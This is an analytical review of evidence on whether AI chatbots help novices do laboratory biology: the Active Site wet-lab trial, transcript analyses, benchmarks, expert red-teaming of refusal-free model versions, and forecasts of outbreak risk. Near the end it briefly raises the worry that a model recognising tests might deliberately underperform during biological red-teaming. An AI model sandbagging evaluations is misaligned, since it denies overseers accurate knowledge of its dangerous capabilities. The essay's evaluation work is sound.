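With only nine successes, chance strongly affects the main figure, as Active Site notes in its summary. If two more people with AI had succeeded and two fewer without it, the ratio would have been about 2 instead of 0.79. The main outcome also leaves out most of what happened in the laboratory. Virus production succeeded for 14 people with AI and nine without it, and cloning for 12 with AI and 14 without it. The AI group had slightly more successes at these two tasks combined, but fewer people in it succeeded at both.

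Secret use of AI by the control group is unlikely to explain the result. In the exit survey, four of the group's 76 participants said they had occasionally used AI for the study, and leaving them out of the analysis did not change any conclusion.

### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. More participants give a trial more power, but when success is rare, power depends mainly on how many people succeed.

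The planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. In groups of this size, that would have meant about 14 successes without AI and 31 with it, and a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. In fact, five participants succeeded without AI and four with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey had also overestimated the success rates, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

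The planners overestimated how well the internet-only group would do at two of the tasks. They expected 58.5% to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. In cell culture, 55% succeeded, close to the 53% they had planned for, although Hong and colleagues write that it went much better without AI than they had anticipated.

Suppose that AI doubled the success rate in a trial with about 76 people per group. If the rate rose from 20% to 40%, the trial would detect the difference more than 85% of the time. If it rose from 10% to 20%, the chance of detection would be about 55%, and from 6.6% to 13.2%, only about 40%. At those lowest rates, the trial would produce about five successes in one group and ten in the other, and chance can easily create or hide a gap that small.

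Hong and colleagues calculate from the internet-only group's success rate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a rise in success from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who completed the core sequence, the trial would therefore have missed the effect almost two times out of three. Detecting an effect of that size with 90% power would take roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

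The finding of "no significant difference" therefore leaves room for a large effect in either direction. The interval for the main result ranges from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, perhaps by misleading people, to AI more than doubling it. A trial of this size would also be very unlikely to detect a rise from 6.6% to 9%, even though that would mean over a third more successes for the same number of people trying.

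The data do make very large effects unlikely. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which excludes both the gain of nearly 22 points that the planners assumed and the 15 points that the forecasters expected. The fivefold uplift that Anthropic once treated as a sign of significant additional risk is also far outside the interval for the ratio, although Anthropic was comparing scores on written plans and this trial counted people who succeeded. For novices with 156 hours and the models of mid-2025, then, success remained rare even with AI.

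### Signs of a smaller benefit

The other analyses mostly favour AI, but they don't all deserve the same weight, because the researchers planned some of them in advance and added others after seeing the data.

Success at each task was a planned secondary outcome. Cell culture came closest to a significant difference (P = 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). The plan also included a supporting analysis of the 128 people who kept up their attendance, usually by coming to at least 35 sessions. Among them, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). Restricting the comparison to these people can bias it, because they decided whether to keep coming after they knew which group they were in. The risk seems small here, since the analysis left out 13 people from one group and 12 from the other.

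A more serious worry is that the researchers tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. With four independent tests and no real effects, there is about a 19% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05. Hong and colleagues argue that a correction would be too strict because each task measures a different skill. This argument is defensible if the question is about cell culture alone, but less so for a reader who notices cell culture only because it had the best result.

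A planned exploratory analysis also favored the AI group. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (95% interval, one to eleven days). This average counts people who had not yet succeeded as still waiting, so it reflects a higher success rate as well as faster work. Among participants who succeeded, those with AI needed a median of three attempts, compared with four for those without.

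AI probably did help with cell culture, although the planners had expected it to help more with cloning. They had assumed a gain of five percentage points in cell culture and 27 in cloning, but the observed differences were a gain of about 14 points in cell culture and a loss of about three in cloning. Cell culture depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that many people regard as typical tacit knowledge. Yet more than half of the novices managed it even without AI or a teacher.

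Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers afterwards built a Bayesian model that combines the results from all five tasks. It assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so each task's result also informs the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

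The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps on a typical task, and about a one in seven chance that it makes no difference or hinders. Other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the result does not depend on one technical choice. But the researchers turned to this method only after the planned analysis had proved uninformative, and it also uses data from tasks outside the core sequence. Among the tasks it combines, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.3 for pipetting or 1.8 for cell culture. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore describes a mix of easy and hard tasks, and it is less reassuring about a hard task that few people can do unaided.

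The researchers also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. The steps are far from independent, because the same people attempted all four tasks and anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. An early lead therefore tends to persist. This makes the result weaker evidence that AI helped than a lead on 21 of 22 independent steps, which would be almost impossible if AI had no effect. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

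Some of the steps were also easy to reach. The first step in each task was to report having started, and in three tasks the second was to request materials, whether or not they were the right ones. The planned measure of partial progress was stricter, with one milestone per task.

| Task | Reached milestone with AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75% | 64% |
| Molecular cloning | 29% | 24% |
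| Virus production | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| RNA measurement | 18% | 9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The AI group was not ahead on the milestone for virus production. The 22 steps omit that milestone and use a lower threshold at that point, so the step count makes the AI group's advantage look more uniform than the planned measure does. Both measures are consistent with AI helping people to get started and to get further, but neither shows that it helped them finish.

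### What the trial left out and what it may have understated

Participants worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, so they did not have to obtain materials or set up a workspace. For safety, the organisers kept the tasks biologically separate, so that the product of one could not be used in the next, and simplified some of them, especially the cloning. A participant who "completed the core sequence" had therefore passed three separate exercises but had not made a virus from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that such a person could set up a laboratory or run a complete project.

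Because of these omissions, the success rates of both groups overstate what novices could do on their own. The effect on uplift is harder to predict. If AI helps more with planning and organising than with bench work, leaving out those tasks made AI look less useful. But if the missing parts depend mostly on money, facilities and contacts, AI might add even less to the whole project than it did to the exercises.

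Time is a clearer limitation, because participants could use AI only during the sessions and had agreed not to study at home. Some tasks also started late, and participants could not begin measuring RNA until the 23rd session. The AI group had got further through most of the steps, so more of its members might have finished with a few more months. The internet-only group would have used that time too, so a longer trial would not necessarily show a larger gap between the groups.

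A trial cannot easily reproduce the motivation of someone determined to succeed. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, but 25 stopped early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not finishing. A determined person might persist longer and put more effort into learning to use a chatbot well.

Over the eight weeks, some people in the AI group hardly used the chatbots, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, notes in a post for the evaluation group METR that such a trial measures a model's ability together with the participants' ability to use it (METR, 2026). As an example, he says that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, which might have helped with troubleshooting. That share may be too high, because the count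 covers only OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, not Claude.

Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and they take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. Statistical power is again a concern, because the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with a strong link or none. People also chose how much to use the chatbots, and those who were struggling may have asked the most questions, which would hide a benefit.

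In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Videos can show what a technique looks like, so the internet-only group already had good instruction for some of the manual work.

Other features of the design could have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Most people who want to learn a laboratory technique would ask someone who knows it or post a question online. The trial prevented this in both groups, and a chatbot is presumably more useful to someone with nobody else to ask. Real users would also have to get past the safeguards that the organisers had switched off.

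### Evidence from other laboratories and newer models

The British government's AI Security Institute has been more positive about what novices can do. According to Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a chatbot. The institute also found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a demanding virology task as those using the internet alone.

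These findings do not contradict the Active Site trial. The trial also showed that novices "can succeed", since four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The fivefold figure compares people with and without AI on writing a protocol, not on carrying it out.

The results of the Active Site trial were out of date almost as soon as it ended. METR counts four frontier models released while the trial was running. Participants received GPT-5 only in the last weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so the results mostly describe the models available in June 2025.

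No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues, who had analysed the participants' chatbot transcripts, wrote that future studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial.

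According to METR, skilled staff are harder to find than money for a trial like this. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Much of the trial's cost is fixed, so giving participants one more model adds little. But a team of four worked on it for more than a year, while a company typically has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, covering several models at once, to check the benchmarks that companies would keep running on each new model.

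That schedule assumes a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It can do so for a model that runs on its own servers, but not for an open-weight model.

Even regular trials with novices would leave out the specialists whom AI might help to do something new. METR wants researchers to start piloting studies with specialists now, because these will be harder to run. Specialists are harder to recruit than students, and novel research has no established protocol to judge success against.

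## Why test scores and laboratory results disagree

Novices with AI were about 3.5 times as accurate on written tasks as those without it, but in the laboratory, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core sequence. Both studies used mostly the same models from mid-2025, so different models can't explain the gap. Scale AI introduced the written study by suggesting that a language model can sometimes stand in for years of biology study within hours, but the laboratory participants had 156 hours and still didn't benefit on this measure.

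Researchers have offered several explanations. The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit, bench work may need skills that text can't teach, the models may have given wrong advice, novices may not have known how to get good advice, and the written tests may suit experts better than beginners. More than one can be true. Which ones are true matters because better models would correct wrong advice much more readily than a novice's lack of manual skill.

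### How much of the gap could be chance

The written study's results are consistent with accuracy being 2.4 to 5.3 times as high with AI. In the laboratory study, the intervals for success with AI relative to without it extend to 2.62 for completing all three core tasks, 3.29 for virus production and 4.43 for RNA measurement. These intervals overlap with the written study's, so the two studies may not disagree on these outcomes. Success rates for pipetting and cell culture could not have been 2.4 times as high with AI, because too many people succeeded without it.

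In the remaining task, molecular cloning, a fivefold gain was possible because only 18% of the internet-only group succeeded, but the observed ratio was 0.85 and the upper end of the interval was 1.69. One poor result among five tasks could be bad luck. Still, cloning shows the clearest conflict between the written and laboratory results, and it is also the task with the best evidence of what went wrong.

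### What difficult bench work does not explain

If the models gave good plans that the novices couldn't carry out, that would explain why few people succeeded, but not why AI made so little difference.

Difficult bench work can make a benefit from AI hard to detect without removing it, because it makes success rare. Suppose that 20% of people with only the internet arrive at a sound plan, that AI raises this to 60%, and that one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. Success then rises from 2% to 6%, so people with AI are three times as likely to succeed. In a trial the size of Active Site's, that would mean one or two successes without AI and four or five with it, which is too few to distinguish the difference from chance.

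A true ratio close to one would need another explanation. AI may not have improved the plans much, or the internet-only group may already have had good ones. Or the people who got a sound plan only because of AI may have been worse at bench work than those who would have found one anyway.

The trial's original data seemed to show that planning was not the problem. In the cloning task, participants had to choose their materials and method before starting the bench work. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested any materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench.

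### The transcript analysis

In an analysis published in November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND used study records, chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what each of these participants had done. Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones, so the researchers classified people by what they used in their last attempt.

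| Stage | People with AI | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Under the original coding, 12 of the 56 people counted as getting the materials right (21%) went on to succeed. After the recoding, 12 of 29 (41%) did. The recoding reclassified the other 27 from failing at the bench to failing before they got there. Choosing materials required only a computer, so a lack of manual skill did not stop these 27 people.

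Rodriguez and colleagues write that success at the bench could be "as high as 41%". This may be an overestimate for the whole group, because it comes from the 29 people who worked out the right materials and method. They may also have been more careful, more persistent or quicker to learn, and so better at the bench work. The 31 who chose wrongly might have done worse than 41% even with the right materials and method. The group of 29 is also small, and treating it as a random sample gives a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%, without allowing for selection.

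Using the last attempt can also distort the success rate in either direction. Someone might begin with the right materials, make a mistake at the bench, wrongly blame the materials and switch to others. The recoding counts this person as having chosen wrongly, although the original failure was manual. Removing such people from the 29 makes the success rate look higher. Someone who found the right combination just before the trial ended would make it look lower, because they would count as a bench failure after having had little time to succeed. The counts alone don't show which case was more common.

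We can put rough limits on how many successes the wrong choices prevented. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. If the 31 who chose wrongly had succeeded at only half that rate, the total would have been about 18. Even 25 successes might not have changed the main result. Of the 12 people with AI who succeeded at cloning, four completed the whole core sequence. The same proportion of 25 would be about eight people, or 11% of the group, compared with 6.6% without AI. The trial would probably not have detected a difference of that size.

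Wrong choices in the AI group explain the lack of uplift only if people without AI chose at least as well. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI first requested materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. That comparison used the original coding, which was too generous, but it suggests that the models made people faster at this step without making them more accurate.

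We also can't tell from the number of wrong choices how many the models caused. A participant could ignore good advice or leave out information that the model needed. The transcripts are better evidence, and both research teams found that the models often gave wrong answers about cloning. Hong and colleagues contrast this with cell culture, where participants could get usable step-by-step instructions. This fits the trial's results, in which AI seemed to help with cell culture but not with cloning.

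Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but we can't tell from it how many participants would have succeeded with a newer model. Asking a newer model an old question tests only one reply. A participant who received a better reply would have asked different follow-up questions, and might have misunderstood or rejected the advice. They would then have had to do the bench work, and the success rate for that work is known only for the selected 29. The researchers also chose this step partly because they expected models to be especially useful there, so the improvement may be smaller at other steps.

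### Novices' questions and experts' questions

A beginner may not get the right answer even from a model that can produce it. Medical advice is a useful comparison because it involves no manual skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models on descriptions of medical cases, then had members of the public work through cases with the same models' help. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models chose the appropriate next step in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them. On both measures, people using the models did no better than the control group.

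A gap between test scores and practical benefit can therefore arise entirely in the conversation between user and model. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem in the written biology study, where models working alone often outscored the novices who used them.

The laboratory trial also provides some evidence of this. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than newer models do. People with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most of them did try to use it. Yet between the second and eighth weeks they came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Because both groups reported similar effort and frustration, Hong and colleagues attributed the AI group's disappointment to the chatbots rather than to the difficulty of the work.

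It is less clear that better use of the chatbots would have made the difference. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52), and previous experience with language models did not predict success. The only measured trait that clearly predicted success was nonverbal reasoning, as scored on a puzzle test at the end of the trial. People who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of success (odds ratio 1.91), and the relationship was about as strong without AI as with it. Perhaps the people who did well were better at working things out, whatever resources they had.

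A closely related explanation is that benchmarks suit experts. Experts ask better questions and can discard bad answers, which Hong and colleagues think may be why demonstrations in which trained researchers worked with AI look more impressive than the trial.

However, even researchers who know what to ask seem to get less help from AI at the bench than elsewhere. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory. Novices' poor questions can't explain this difference. The result doesn't show that a lack of manual skill is the obstacle either, because some laboratory work is slow for reasons that advice doesn't affect, such as waiting for cells to grow.

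### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who consider tacit knowledge a strong barrier can cite several pieces of evidence. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, write that a lack of skill often hinders untrained people in biology more than a lack of knowledge does. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants in the larger trial preferred YouTube to any single chatbot because watching someone teaches clean technique better than text does. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the written study and the laboratory trial, interprets the two together as a sign that AI is lowering intellectual barriers faster than physical ones.

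Jia and colleagues reply that this barrier consists mostly of things people learn all the time. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Each year about 7,500 students, some still at school, compete in iGEM, an international contest in engineering living things. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues add that instructions are easy to find and that many procedures still work after a fair number of mistakes. They also argue that some dangerous outcomes may not require expert judgement.

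Most of these examples involve teaching. A biology student has instructors, and an iGEM team usually has mentors, so their success shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills but not that they can do so alone. The Active Site trial tested people without teachers, and its results partly support both sides. Even without AI, most participants managed pipetting and cell culture, but few succeeded at cloning or virus production.

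Those failures don't count strongly against Jia and colleagues. They estimate that a beginner needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in order and on time, and about as long to learn to recognise common failures. The trial's 156 hours amount to about four full-time weeks, so by that estimate many participants would still have been learning when it ended. A trial would have to last several times as long to test whether the barrier would stop a patient beginner.

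The pattern of results across tasks is stronger evidence against the idea that AI can't help with manual skills. Pipetting is probably the most purely manual of the five tasks, and among participants who succeeded at it, those with AI needed a median of five attempts, compared with eight for those without. Active Site also reports that the chatbots helped modestly with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. The AI group did worst, relative to the internet-only group, in cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in choices made at a computer. If tacit knowledge were the main reason for the lack of uplift, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

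The barrier is still real, since more than half of the 29 people who chose correctly failed at cloning. But for this task, it seems wrong to claim that mid-2025 models had solved the intellectual part and left only the manual part. The two SecureBio publications shouldn't count as fully independent support for that conclusion, since Mak is an author of both.

*From Protocol to Pipette* proposes a test in which a novice uses AI to plan an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. With a harmless proxy task, this could separate the explanations better than another trial of the same design. If trained staff succeeded much more often with plans written with AI than with plans written without it, that would show that AI improves the plans and that novices lack the manual skill to carry them out. If both sets of plans failed equally often, the problem would be the AI's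 advice or how the novices used it. The test would also be relevant to risk, because an attacker who could get others to do the laboratory work would not need to learn it.

### Whether novices are the right people to study

Critics of the focus on novices argue that experts would benefit first, because they may need help with only one or two difficult steps. By the time AI can guide a beginner through a whole project, it may have been giving dangerous help to more skilled people for years, so a policy that waits for uplift among novices could react too late. Two past cases give this worry some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators concluded that an Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

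The usual answer is that there are far more novices than experts. Both arguments can be right, because the danger may come first from specialists and later mostly from novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one specialist and 1,000 novices want to carry out an attack. Without AI, the specialist has a 20% chance of success and each novice 0.01%. The expected number of successful attacks is therefore 0.2 from the specialist and 0.1 from the novices. An early model doubles the specialist's chance and does nothing for novices, so the figures become 0.4 and 0.1. A later model raises each novice's chance to 0.1%, which brings the novices' figure to 1, more than twice the specialist's.

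The trial offers little evidence about which people AI helps most. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped participants with more biology experience more than others at cell culture. But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so the trial mostly compared beginners whose experience differed only slightly.

No comparable public trial of specialists seems to exist. Experts differ so much that two small groups could easily be unequal from the start. One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar one without it, and half start with AI. This compares each expert with themselves, but those who start with AI may learn things from it that help them on the second task, which shrinks the measured benefit of AI. The two tasks also have to be equally difficult, which is hard to arrange for original research. METR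 adds that studies of dangerous expert work would need stricter oversight.

People between these extremes, such as biology graduates with some laboratory experience, may be a better starting point. They are easier to recruit than specialists. They are also more likely than novices to finish a difficult task, so a trial of the same size would have more statistical power.

### Tests that could stand in for trials

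Evaluators can't run a laboratory trial for every new model, so SecureBio wants to find benchmarks that predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. It calls them "correlates of uplift". The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists look for a measurement, such as the level of an antibody in the blood, that predicts whether a person is protected. They can then judge a new vaccine partly by that measurement.

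Researchers would first record how trial participants used AI and find the points where it helped or misled them. They would then look for benchmark questions that test the same points, or write new ones. If one model had led people into a common mistake and another had not, the benchmark should show the same difference. The transcript analysis is an early example of the first step, and the choice of materials and method would be easy to turn into a test.

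A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay had suggested such an analysis of the Active Site transcripts but warned that it would require many assumptions. The benchmark has to measure whatever limits people. If models stop making mistakes about materials, the main obstacle may become bench work or poor questions, and further gains on the benchmark would no longer predict more success. The relationship between scores and success also has to hold for scores higher than any in the trials. SecureBio acknowledges that usefulness can jump once a model passes a certain level, as happened with AI that writes software.

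The benchmark would also have to reflect how real people use models, and simulated users may not be enough. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures of their human participants.

The biggest practical difficulty in correlating benchmark scores with uplift is that it takes several trials. Active Site's participants could switch freely between models, so the trial gives only one, very uncertain estimate of uplift for all the models together. If benchmark scores and uplift were unrelated, three trials would still produce a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in seven. With six trials, this would happen less than one time in a hundred. At METR's proposed rate of two trials a year, six would take about three years. Assigning separate groups to different models would provide more comparisons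 per trial, but each group would need enough people to give a useful estimate.

### Trials and the pace of releases

Laboratory trials are slow compared with AI development, but they aren't always more expensive than benchmarks. The Active Site trial cost less than LAB-Bench. METR points out that models often pass the expert level on a benchmark within months. If the benchmark was useful mainly for showing that models were worse than experts, its cost per useful year is closer to that of a trial. But a benchmark is still far cheaper to repeat, and a trial with enough participants to detect a near-doubling of the success rate would cost more than the $1.9 million that Active Site's did. It would cost about $11 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, but the total should be lower because some costs are fixed.

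The delay before results appear is harder to reduce. The laboratory work ran from late June to late August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. The transcript analysis followed in November, more than 14 months after the last session. If frontier models had kept coming out as fast as they did during the laboratory work, about a dozen more would have appeared before the results did.

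This delay matters more when a trial finds little or no uplift, because the next model may give better advice. A finding of substantial uplift remains useful after the model is out of date because, as another reader of SecureBio's essay observed, if one model clearly helps people, a more capable successor presumably does too, and the question becomes whether its safeguards work. The Active Site trial found little or no uplift, and the evidence that newer models have stopped making some of the old mistakes is a good reason not to apply its result to them.

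METR suggests that a continuous trial might be possible if policymakers needed constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and give them each new model as it came out. This would shorten the wait for results and provide more of the comparisons needed to calibrate benchmarks, but it would require a permanent laboratory and staff.

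## Expert red-teaming and forecasts

Evaluators rely on judgement for questions about risk that even a permanent laboratory could not answer. A trial with harmless proxy tasks can't show whether a model would suggest a new kind of threat, and no experiment can measure how likely an attack is. In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely, follow up on its answers and report what they think it could add to what people can already do. In forecasting studies, experts and practised forecasters give numerical estimates of quantities that no test measures.

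### What specialists find by asking

Specialists who question a model in conversation can pursue surprising answers that the writers of a fixed test did not anticipate. SecureBio includes such conversations, which it calls manual assessments, in its testing of OpenAI's models. In April 2026, three of its staff, who had doctorates and 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning two test versions of GPT-5.5. SecureBio reports that they found the scientific reasoning strong and nuanced. In one conversation, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that was still unpublished. The model also misread some papers and repeated a false conclusion until an expert pointed out the mistake. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still a critical concern.

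Two of the three experts had trouble finding the limits of the model's knowledge in their own fields because it so often refused to answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's experts therefore used a "railfree" version with neither filters nor trained refusals. According to SecureBio, they reported that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" but still needed human input because of its limited judgement and perspective.

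The assessors had no control group, so "uplift" has a looser meaning here than in a trial. They estimated from experience how the work would have gone without the model, which they are well placed to do for their own specialities.

### Two scientists and GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI described a new exercise addressing the fear that AI could make the worst attacks worse. According to the system card, which Turner quotes, two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra in a secure setting, trying to draw out sensitive, non-public information about existing and new biological threats. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who is starting to look for dangerous ideas. They reported that the model showed "weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine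 known concepts into creative or novel threats.

A program could not have marked this test, because an answer key cannot include new ideas. The two scientists could recognise an old idea in new words and dismiss one that sounded alarming but made no biological sense. However, they could not confirm that a plausible new idea would work, because that would take a dangerous experiment.

The short prompts also limit the conclusion, because they only test what the model offers someone who brings little to the conversation, and a specialist would bring much more. When SecureBio's experts gave GPT-5.5, an older model than GPT-6.2 Astra, published research to build on, it suggested creative and well-informed next steps. The tasks and judges were different, so we can't compare the two results directly. But both results would make sense if models are poor at finding a starting point and good at developing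 one that an expert supplies. In that case, we could conclude little from the November verdict about how much the model would help specialists.

The published verdict also covers only new threats, although the scientists had been looking for information on existing ones too. Known threats may matter more, and a model with no original ideas could still help people replicate them. Fortune (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company was more worried about people replicating "things that experts already are very familiar with" than about entirely new threats.

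### Who looked, and for how long

A clear example of the capability would have shown that it exists, but the two scientists' failure to find one is harder to interpret. If half of all comparable experts would have found the capability, two chosen at random would both miss it 25% of the time. If only one in five would have found it, both would miss it 64% of the time, and it would take 14 experts to bring the chance that all of them miss it below 5%. These figures assume that the experts work independently. Two scientists from the same field have read much of the same literature and will probably try similar questions, so adding the second may help less than the calculation suggests.

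The length of an assessment has a similar effect. Suppose a skilled user finds something dangerous once every 100 hours on average. A 22-hour assessment, the length of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5, would miss it about 80% of the time. Someone who spent 500 hours would almost certainly find it, but assessors rarely have that long before a release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on November 13. The manual assessment was one of four parts of that work.

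More people and hours would not help if the model deliberately performed badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that this could affect the biological results in general, because OpenAI saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested than it had with GPT-6 Astra. There is no published evidence that this affected the two scientists' exercise.

### Checking findings that stay secret

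OpenAI kept the details within the testing group because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas. That is a good reason, but outsiders have only a two-sentence conclusion to go on. Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI found that companies generally publish too little about evaluations other than benchmarks for readers to tell what the measured performance means.

Much of the missing information would be harmless to publish. OpenAI could disclose how many hours the scientists spent, how many ideas they judged, and what they would have counted as a strong performance. SecureBio similarly discloses which versions of a model it could use for its own assessments, whether it received funding, and whether it thinks its access was insufficient. Readers can then judge the conditions of the work without seeing the dangerous parts.

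People who can be trusted with the dangerous parts of a red-teaming record need to review them. Hong and colleagues report that the Active Site trial had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, who assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. A similar board could read the full record of a red-teaming exercise. Its members would need to be independent, which is not always easy to arrange. Two of the trial's funders, including the AI companies' industry body, each had a representative on the trial's board.

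A trusted reader can confirm that the verdict matches the record, but not that other experts would have reached it. Testing that would require a second pair of scientists to repeat the exercise without seeing the first pair's report. It would also help if the experts rated a mix of the model's ideas and people's ideas without knowing which were which. The published verdict lacks this human baseline, which matters because most scientists might also struggle to invent a new biological threat from a one-line prompt.

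### How well people predicted the laboratory trial

Forecasts have an advantage over red-teaming verdicts because they can sometimes be checked against what later happens. In August 2025, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute about its laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues then asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices in the trial would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

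| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's estimate fell between those of the other two groups. Overall, respondents overestimated success without AI by a factor of almost two and success with AI by a factor of five.

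The 12% forecast for the group without AI was not clearly wrong, since five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 15%. Four successes among the 77 people with AI are consistent with about 1% to 13%, so the 27% forecast and even the superforecasters' 16% were too high. Most forecasters mainly erred by expecting too much from AI. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science studies.

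Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, which is true of the success rates. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, which is closer to the observed ratio than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. Although such ratios are only a rough guide to what individuals expected, the virologists may have misjudged how well beginners would do more than how much AI would help them. The groups were also small. When the researchers resampled the answers, the three groups ranked in the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples.

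### From the trial to an outbreak

Respondents also estimated the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, where "major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 respondents who forecast the trial most accurately, the median was 0.18% and the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. That is still about a 70-fold range, so even they disagreed widely about the risk.

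Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 most accurate respondents. Respondents made notably larger cuts to their forecasts of how many novices could complete a whole virus-making project. They seem to have treated the trial as good evidence about laboratory ability and weaker evidence about outbreaks.

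Parry and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group succeeded compared with 5% of the internet-only group. In this scenario, the median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

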